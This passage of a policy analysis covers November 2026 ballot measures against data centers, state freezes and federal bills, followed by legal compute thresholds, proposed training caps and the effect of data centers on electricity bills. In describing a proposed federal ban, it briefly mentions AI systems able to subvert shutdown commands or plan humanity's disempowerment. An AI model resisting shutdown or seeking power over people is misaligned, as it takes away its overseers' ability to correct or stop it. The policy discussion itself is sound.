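| Approved a six-month halt | 3 | Maine |
| Approved other limits, such as a public vote on large projects | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved an advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected an advisory statement for data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or a developer's terms | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
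| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Only 20 of the 41 measures stop construction, 17 through bans and 3 through six-month halts. Nine were advisory. Mahoney (2026) therefore overstates the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by reporting that voters everywhere but North Dakota banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In Perry, Ohio, for example, developers can still build, but more than 87 percent of voters chose to make data centers that accept tax incentives take out a bond to back their promises of local tax revenue.

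Other outlets give different totals. Fortune counted 45 measures, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The total depends partly on what counts as a data center measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure if the question itself is about data centers, but some of the measures cover any large industrial project. Counting communities also gives a lower total than counting measures. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four parcels of land separately, so Ohio had 21 measures but only 18 communities voting.

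Counts of the states involved vary too. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives thirteen and links to Ballotpedia's page for the whole year. Six measures came to a vote before November, and three more were due in December, including two in Clarksville, Arkansas. Arkansas had no vote in November, and neither did Michigan, where a township referendum on rezoning was due in 2026. The higher figure, thirteen, therefore probably covers all of 2026.

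### Who got to vote?

Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, which is close to what polls would predict. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The agreement matters because voting, unlike answering a poll, has consequences, which for some of these voters included giving up tax revenue.

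However, the places behind the record of 40 wins in 41 were not a random sample. Citizens started more than half of the measures, which takes volunteers, signatures and usually a nearby project to oppose. The record also leaves out the many attempts that fail before the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several from early in the year. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

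Many of the electorates were also small. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 earlier in 2026 to require public approval of large tax-funded development districts. Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000 people, was one of the larger places to vote on a permanent ban. Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, reported in June that it would be the first in the state.

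The one exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Its council had already rezoned 320 acres for a multibillion-dollar data center by the developer Applied Digital. For future large projects, the November measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and a written justification from the city for any approval. Residents rejected it by 325 votes to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor, Blake Hankey, disputes that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. Hankey has a point, since the measure covered other industries and would not have affected the Applied Digital project. Some of the industry's 40 defeats may also not have been simple referendums on data centers.

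### Ohio's 25-megawatt bans

Ohio held more than half of the votes because a volunteer group, Conserve Ohio, had spent the year campaigning for a statewide ban. Its proposed amendment to the state constitution would prohibit building any data center with a monthly demand or peak load above 25 megawatts (Wilson, 2026, *Grassroots Group Pushes Statewide Ban on Large-Scale Data Centers*). News stories sometimes shorten this to "25 megawatts a month," which makes little sense because a megawatt is already a rate. The limit would rule out most modern data centers (Henry, *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers will not be on*).

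The group needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July to put the amendment on the November 2026 ballot. It had about 70,000, or 17 percent, according to WFIN's *Amendment To Ban Data Centers In Ohio Falls Short Of Signatures*. It is now aiming for 2027, but it will need more signatures because Ohio requires 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and turnout this November set a record (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

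Bans were easier to win in Ohio's cities and villages, which can adopt charters that work like local constitutions and that residents can petition to amend. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) lists Conneaut, Defiance, Granville, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury and Trenton. Ballotpedia also counts eight partial bans in the state. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* counts nine measures modeled on the statewide text. The ninth may be Upper Sandusky, where reports differ on whether the amendment bans all data centers or only large ones. Hubbard voters approved a ban by 76 to 24 percent in incomplete results, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Hubbard voters show overwhelming support for data center ban* (2026).

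The bans in these places evidently won votes from supporters of both parties. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, and even the closest of the eight charter votes, in the city of Oregon, gave the ban 60.7 percent. In Piqua, where the ban passed by two to one, voters also recalled the mayor, the vice mayor and another commissioner because they had approved a Meta project a year earlier, according to The Highland County Press. The recall is a simple case of Arnold's theory of traceability, because the project was named, the decision was recorded, and residents could remove the officials on the same day.

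### How a local freeze works

Most local freezes come from an ordinance passed by a city council or county board, usually under its zoning powers, rather than from a ballot measure. The local government stops accepting or approving applications while its staff write permanent rules. The freeze commonly lasts six months to a year, and the council or board can often extend it. Findlay, Ohio, adopted a 12-month freeze in April 2026, and the three Maine measures approved in November last six months each.

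A freeze of this kind gives the council time to write limits on noise, water use or distance from homes. If the zoning code predates 500-megawatt campuses, a developer may otherwise be entitled to a permit because no rule forbids the project. When the freeze ends, a project that meets the new limits can go ahead. The charter bans are much stronger because they set no date after which developers can apply again.

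State law and the wording of the measure determine whether a freeze applies to projects already in progress. A developer who has a valid permit and has begun building usually has a vested right to finish, meaning that a later rule cannot take the permit away. An applicant still waiting for a permit has less protection, though some states judge an application by the rules in force when it was filed. A proposed ordinance can therefore lead developers to file sooner and councils to speed up the vote.

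Ohio shows how uncertain the results can be. The table combines AIStockWire's account with the vote shares reported elsewhere.

| Place | Vote against data centers | Project | Effect by mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 60.7% | Vantage Data Centers | Vantage dropped its plan |
| Wilmington | About 80% | A $6 billion data center | The city cannot go ahead with rezoning the land |
| Trenton | Over 70% | An Amazon site outside the city and a Prologis site inside it | The city cannot annex land for Amazon; the effect on Prologis is unclear |
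| Piqua | About 67% | Meta | Unclear, because the city had already signed agreements |
| Pataskala | Over 70% | Aligned Data Centers | The council had already refused it, and Aligned has gone to court |
| Granville | 82.45% | None | Organizers called the ban largely symbolic |

The only clear cancellation in the table is in Oregon, where Vantage said the project "will not move forward as proposed." That wording leaves open a different design or another town. In Trenton, the vote blocks the annexation of 600 acres for Amazon, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). But the ban applies only within the city limits, so Amazon could still build if it can get approval and utilities without joining the city.

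These cases show how national totals of "blocked or delayed" projects can overstate the computing capacity lost. A tally could count Oregon, Wilmington, Trenton and Pataskala as four blocked projects, though one developer has withdrawn, one is suing and one may not need the city. If Vantage builds the same data center in the next county, the tally would still include Oregon, but the country would have lost no computing capacity. A useful count would subtract whatever each developer built elsewhere over the next year or two.

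Larger places may soon vote, including Columbus, Ohio's capital and largest city. The city has cleared a petition for a ban on large data centers, and supporters need just over 12,000 signatures to put it on the 2027 ballot (Shillcock, 2026, *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027*). That is about 3 percent of the number the statewide amendment needed this year. A Columbus ban would not cover Meta's huge Prometheus campus, which is in New Albany, a suburb with its own government.

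### New York's order

A statewide freeze can cover the towns that local freezes miss. New York has gone furthest. Its legislature passed a freeze bill in 2026, but Gov. Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, instead issued an executive order on 14 July that puts a one-year freeze on data centers above 50 megawatts.

The order gave Hochul control of the terms and took effect without the bill. It also made the freeze easier to withdraw, since a governor acting alone can cancel an executive order but needs the legislature to repeal a statute. The order will expire in July 2027 unless someone extends it.

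A freeze's size threshold determines which projects it affects. The New York order still allows a 40-megawatt data center, which the Pataskala charter would forbid, and the smaller facilities that banks, hospitals and universities use. The order mainly affects the large campuses that AI companies want. Even so, a site just under the order's 50-megawatt threshold could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier for a 20-megawatt building. It would pass 10^26 FLOP, the earlier example of a compute cap, in under three months.

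The one-year freeze may also delay some projects by only a few months, because large data centers take several years to plan, power and build. A developer hoping to open in 2030 can spend the freeze designing the building, negotiating for land and waiting for transformers. But a developer that was about to receive its permits would lose the full year and might move to Pennsylvania or Ohio. The order will affect AI more if New York uses the year to write strict permanent rules, or if other states copy it.

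### Maine's veto and bills elsewhere

Maine's legislature passed a statewide freeze, LD 307, but Gov. Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that communities around the country then turned to ballot measures instead. In November, voters in Maine approved three six-month halts and a partial ban.

Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Mills, has called for a pause on data center construction. If the new legislature passes a bill similar to the one Mills vetoed, Maine could become the first state where both the legislature and the governor have approved a statewide freeze. The effect on AI would be small, because Maine has far fewer data centers than Virginia or Texas.

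Lawmakers in at least 14 states have introduced bills for a temporary ban, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by the Ohio Capital Journal. The states include Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and Republican states such as Oklahoma, South Carolina and South Dakota. The number of bills is a weak measure of support, because a single member can introduce a bill that never gets a hearing. Maine and New York provide better evidence. In both states, a Democratic legislature passed a freeze, but a Democratic governor declined to put the legislature's version into law.

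Governors have reasons to be more cautious about freezes than legislators. They recruit employers, answer for the state budget and take the blame if a large investment goes to a neighboring state. A legislator can vote for a freeze and let the governor deal with the companies.

Conserve Ohio has asked Ohio lawmakers to pass a 12-month freeze before the end of 2026. It can cite 21 local results, but the Republican-controlled legislature would have to act within weeks.

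### Did data centers decide any elections?

Several candidates who criticized data centers won major races in November. The clearest institutional change was in Georgia, where Democrats took control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. They won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when electricity bills were a central issue, then kept both and won a third this year.

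The Georgia commission regulates utilities, so it can influence which power plants get built and how much of the cost falls on households. It does not decide zoning, and a majority of its members cannot directly stop data center construction. The new members could make data centers pay more for power, which would address the complaint about bills without a freeze.

Incoming governors have more direct power. Ruddock reports that Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, called for a statewide pause on construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the incumbent, Greg Abbott, to impose a freeze until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Candidates with similar positions were ahead in Kansas and Alaska on 5 November, but results were still pending. Developers are building on a large scale in Georgia and Texas, so those states matter much more to the industry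 than Maine does.

These results don't show that the data center issue decided those elections. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, according to Ballotpedia's count two days after the election, and took majorities in at least 11 chambers. A swing that broad would have helped Democratic candidates in Georgia and Texas whatever they said about data centers. Ruddock, who is sympathetic to the opponents, also warns that statewide campaigns rarely depend on a single issue and lists corruption, immigration enforcement, and the cost of groceries and gas among voters' other concerns.

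The same problem arose a year earlier, after the November 2025 elections. Fortune (2025) found that the results suggested the issue had resonated, but noted that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind. An exit poll would only partly help, because a voter persuaded by a candidate's argument about data centers could tell a pollster that the main issue was affordability. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers," and Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, presented data centers as part of the rising cost of living.

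Researchers could get a better answer by applying Stokes's method from Ontario to precincts near proposed data centers. Until someone does, the ballot measures and the recall in Piqua are better evidence than any candidate's victory, because in those votes, voters considered data centers separately from the choice of party.

### The push in Congress

On 17 November, two weeks after the election, House Democrats called for a national freeze, but the Sanders bill has not advanced and will expire with the current Congress in early January. The new Congress will be more favorable to a freeze because Democrats will control both chambers and can decide which bills get hearings. Pallone, who supports a national freeze on different terms, is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and is in line to lead it. A hearing on some version of a freeze in 2027 seems quite likely.

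The House bill had 15 declared supporters in late August, far short of the 218 votes that make a majority. Some of the new Democratic senators who campaigned on data centers have asked for less than Sanders has. El-Sayed told local reporters that he supported a local freeze in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, and federal regulation of the industry. James Talarico of Texas wants to end his state's sales tax exemption for data centers, an exemption that the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost about $3.3 billion.

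Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, whose administration has made building AI infrastructure a priority, could veto any bill that passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A national freeze before January 2029 would therefore need either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes. Hawley is so far the only Republican senator prominently calling for a freeze.

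## What has become of attempts to limit training compute?

Neither the United States nor the European Union caps the computation used to train an AI model. Several laws set a computation threshold, but only for reporting. Caps exist only as proposals, and the best-known bill in Congress against superintelligence would ban capabilities rather than limit computation.

### The numbers already in law

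| Measure | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training runs and safety tests to the government | Not in force since January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors | Never became law |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each model; large firms also publish a safety framework | In force |
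| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Large firms publish safety plans and report incidents | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | In force |

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A company planning a training run above it had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, how it would protect the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry, and the order gave officials no power to refuse a training run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

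Biden's administration came closer to licensing with an export rule issued a week before it left office. Companies would have needed a licence to export the most powerful closed models if training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. They could still have trained a model of any size at home. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025.

California's SB 1047 was stricter than the American laws that followed. It would have required developers to have a safety plan before training began and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it set no maximum model size. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous and that a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security, objections that apply equally well to a compute cap.

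A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Lawmakers had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures," so a company could meet this part of the law by honestly describing fairly weak precautions.

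Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. This settles one of the drafting problems with counting computation, because a developer cannot get under the threshold by moving work into a later stage.

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gov. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

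The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, which the 20-megawatt building in the earlier example would reach in about three weeks. EU law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk," though its developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of companies that develop such models, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the Commission has to use this power case by case, usually after the company has finished training the model.

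Legislators have a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma: acting early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The state has also had to decide how to count FLOP and which companies must count it, and a cap would need the same rules. On 18 November 2026 the state released next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards would go further than SB 53, but they would not necessarily limit the size of a training run.

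### Proposals for a real ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would put a hard cap on training compute. Member countries, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be allowed but monitored.

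These limits are very low. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times MIRI's cap. The 100,000-chip data center described earlier would reach that cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

To enforce the cap, governments would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15, so they would need

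10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years,

to reach the cap. Someone could hide a cluster that small, but it would be almost useless for a forbidden training run. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, since a discovery of that kind would let people do more with the computation they were still allowed.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity." MeriTalk reports that the bill would also forbid systems able to subvert shutdown commands. The summary gives no compute threshold, so the permanent ban limits capabilities rather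 than training compute.

The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The summary doesn't define "advanced," and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill on 3 September. One way to make the pause enforceable would be to define "advanced" by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can calculate that before starting, while nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. The sponsors seem to expect that some violations will be discovered late, since their agency would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence."

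The Sanders bill on data centers sets no fines, but under this bill individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face a "corporate death penalty." Its definition of superintelligence is broad for a law with such severe penalties, because it covers AI that matches human performance, a much lower bar than the word usually implies. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

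Reason also reported that Casar has called a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would fit the fear of losing control more closely than a limit on model size does, but lawmakers would have to decide how much AI help in building AI to allow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that companies increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its research AI performs and how it divides up its computing power. Regulators would need figures like these, and some way to check them, to enforce Casar's ban.

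A company that obeyed a cap on each training run could still do as many runs as it liked. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict the total computation a company spends on making AI more capable. It is hard to decide what should count towards that total. Counting everything a company does would be simple, but they want to leave room for safety research and for serving customers. Companies would then have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow. Their proposal would close the loophole, but it would be even harder to explain at a public meeting than a cap on each run.

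### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and a legislature caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. After two years, a company can do within the cap what once took

10^26 × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

To keep permitting only the original level of ability, the legislature would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25.

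The rate makes a large difference:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a 10^26 cap admits after two years | Cap needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.8 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 10^24 |

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites the slowest of these rates, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. A threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012.

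Results from 2026 suggest that both rates are now too low. Magic, a start-up building AI for programming, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The comparison covers how well the two models predict text before any later training. It measures a gap between two developers' methods, not a yearly rate, but a gap that large shows how fast a number in a statute could go out of date. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much computation, for about $4 million, and outperformed every open model available at that stage of training. By Magic's description, that run used roughly 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so even MIRI's cap would only just have stopped it.

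The largest companies have become more efficient too. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less, according to company figures discussed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). These totals include reinforcement learning, and some of the models advanced the state of the art. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more.

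A cap of 10^26 FLOP, the number in all four American measures in the table of laws, would therefore have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models as it did. Those models also fall below California's threshold, so SB 53 would not require a transparency report for them. backslashN thinks the figures are bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, because computers too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models.

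Lawyers and policy analysts have opposite worries about California's compute threshold. Orrick, a law firm, expects more models to exceed it as companies spend more on training, which would bring smaller developers under the law. Reason Foundation expects the threshold to miss new models that are just as powerful but take less computation. Both can happen at once if inefficient models exceed the threshold while better ones stay below it.

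Someone therefore has to keep revising the compute threshold, and the laws assign that job differently. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its definition every year by regulation, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The legislature must then pass a new law to adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

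Revising a compute cap would be much more contentious than revising a reporting threshold. At a threefold rate, lawmakers would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep its effect constant. Each cut would make some planned training run illegal, so the company planning it would have good reason to fight the change. Lawmakers could avoid those votes by letting an agency lower the cap, but then a president who disliked the policy could appoint someone who wouldn't lower it. If Congress deadlocked, the construction freeze in the Sanders bill would stay in force, while a fixed cap would become slightly less restrictive each month.

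### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit that better training methods would not weaken in the way they weaken a compute cap. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

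Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. Testers show the model a passage it has never seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each piece that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a legal limit would set a minimum perplexity.

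Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argued that the rules must be shared, because a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals.

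The proposal leaves out most of the details a rule would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a fair description of the post, although a later agreement could supply the missing numbers.

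Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. He added that companies could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it would not apply.

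A FLOP total that includes every stage, like California's, avoids the first and third of Kaplan's problems. The advantage of perplexity is that it reflects improvements in pretraining methods, so lawmakers would not have to keep tightening the limit to account for them. Lawmakers could combine the two measures, using a perplexity limit for pretraining and a compute limit for the later stages.

Perplexity, however, is harder for outsiders to assess than training compute. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can at least estimate a FLOP count. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model and the test text, and the same model gets different scores on different texts. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its 13 published models on part of its own codebase, so nobody outside the company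 can repeat the test. They found that loss on this text fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster. Few voters could say whether either rate should worry them, though the change looks dramatic on a chart.

OpenAI's stated goal is easier to understand than how it would be measured. A limit on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" concerns something voters care about, unlike a limit of "no more than 10^26 FLOP". But if a newspaper reported that a company had broken the intelligence limit, readers would have to trust whoever ran the test. The public would also have no part in setting the limit, because under Pachocki's plan each company would adopt the limits as its own commitment.

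### The case for a cap

Supporters of a compute cap can say it would affect very few companies. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reported that analysts thought only a small number of models had passed 10^26 FLOP, and that Epoch AI projected around ten by 2026. The number is small because training at this scale is expensive. The 29-day run described earlier takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. No hospital, school or small business is planning to spend that much on training one model. Customers could keep using the AI products they already had, and construction workers would keep their jobs.

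Large training runs are also fairly easy for a government to find. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that companies need scarce chips and a lot of energy to scale up training, so regulators can track which companies are doing so and roughly predict how capable the next model will be. Like a fixed cap, this works less well as efficiency improves.

Supporters of a compute cap could also campaign on its actual purpose instead of on water use or electricity bills. They would say that very powerful models might be dangerous and that companies should not train them yet. Voters may reject that argument, but they would know what they were voting on, and cheaper electricity would not resolve the safety concern.

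A cap that affects very few companies may no longer slow AI much. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a cap would have to be well below that to stop similar models. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the largest legal training run would cost about $1.4 million on the same assumptions, and the cap would also restrict start-ups, university laboratories and companies training models for narrow purposes. Each cut to the cap would add opponents, including many who could truthfully say they were not trying to build superintelligence.

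## Can cheaper power and payments to residents end the demand for a freeze?

Electricity costs are among the main complaints against data centers. Companies and governments can address them by building more power plants, making data centers pay more of the cost of serving them, or sharing the proceeds with residents. Offers like these do well in polls. But companies and politicians made several of them in 2026, and opposition kept rising.

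### The case for more supply

Supporters of energy-abundance politics, who come from both parties, want the country to meet rising demand for power by increasing supply. They think the problem is a shortage of supply, and that a construction freeze wrongly responds by limiting demand.

On the right, Lincicome (2026), in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is*, argues that the problem is slow permitting and long waits to connect to the grid. Lincicome, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes the policy writer Roger Pielke Jr.'s argument that blocking construction "treats the symptom rather than the disease." Subsidies for data centers are perhaps the only complaint from freeze supporters that he considers legitimate, and he would end them. He would also let developers build private grids not connected to the public one. This would keep the developers' costs off other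 customers' bills, but the private grids would still compete with the public grid for gas and turbines.

Hsie and Whittaker (2026) call a freeze "understandable, but misguided" in *Electricity Affordability in the Age of AI*, a memo for Third Way, a center-left think tank that works mainly with moderate Democrats. They argue that bills would keep rising even without new data centers, because inflation, an aging grid and wildfires also raise costs. They want faster federal permits, more power from every source and rules that make data centers pay their fair share. They trust private power less than Lincicome does, because they expect most data centers with their own plants to need the grid for backup.

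Politicians in both parties have adopted parts of this program. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer made "fair share" payments part of his party's plan on energy costs, according to E&E News' *Data center moratorium a fault line in Dem primaries*. The Trump administration has asked technology companies to "build, bring or buy" new power and has recommended faster permits, The Washington Times (2026) reported. But in February, Fortune (2026) found little consensus on what a fair share is.

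The main weakness of this plan is how long it takes. Power projects typically need about four and a half years to connect to the grid, according to The Washington Times. At that pace, a family struggling with its bill now would get no help until about 2031. Pielke estimates that new transmission lines take six to ten years.

High energy prices helped supporters of more drilling in 2008, when Congress let a freeze on offshore drilling lapse. But that freeze limited energy supply. Because a freeze on data centers would instead limit energy demand, high prices can make it more popular.

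### How a data center changes other people's bills

A data center can lower its neighbors' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the power system. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants, lines and substations and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents of fixed cost on each one. A data center that draws a steady 200 megawatts then buys another

200,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

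If the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed cost falls to $1 billion ÷ 11.75 billion, or about 8.5 cents. If it has to spend another $300 million a year on equipment, the cost rises to about 11.1 cents. The data center lowers the average as long as the extra spending stays below $175 million a year. This assumes everyone pays the same rate, but large customers usually pay less, which leaves smaller savings for households.

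Some evidence suggests that the savings have been larger than the costs. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers modestly lowered average American electricity rates from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, so comparing states directly could mislead. Watten and colleagues instead predicted data center growth from each state's mileage in the 1947 interstate highway plan, which should have little to do with recent electricity prices once population and economic output are taken into account. They found that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity cut residential rates by about 0.4 percent.

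Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund. Highway miles are a fairly weak predictor of data centers, but a statistical test designed for weak predictors still rejected the idea that data centers had raised rates. Watten and colleagues warn, however, that a supply shortage could reverse the effect.

A shortage has already raised prices in PJM, the grid serving 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and the District of Columbia. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which plant owners promise to be available when demand peaks. Winning plants generally get the same price, so a small shortage also raises what customers pay for plants that already exist. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a recent auction added $6.3 billion in charges. It also cites an estimate by the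 consulting firm E3 that growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, caused about half of the rise in PJM's capacity price between 2024–25 and 2025–26. Plant retirements, limited supply and changes to the market's rules and programs caused the rest.

Data centers have affected prices less elsewhere. Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026) describes a review of state data that found no statistically significant link between data centers and fast price increases. Fortune reported in June that storm damage and utilities' capital spending have probably mattered more in most of the country.

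Texas is a useful example of what could happen next. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 projects announced in the state, which would together draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. The main estimate covers May to October and assumes 2023 weather. The last column of the table applies the results to a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the national average.

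| Scenario | Rise per kilowatt-hour | Rise in a monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.64 cents | About $15 |
| New gas plants beside the data centers too | 0.92 cents | About $8 |
| Existing sites only, and data centers left out of the sharing of transmission costs | 1.87 cents | About $17 |

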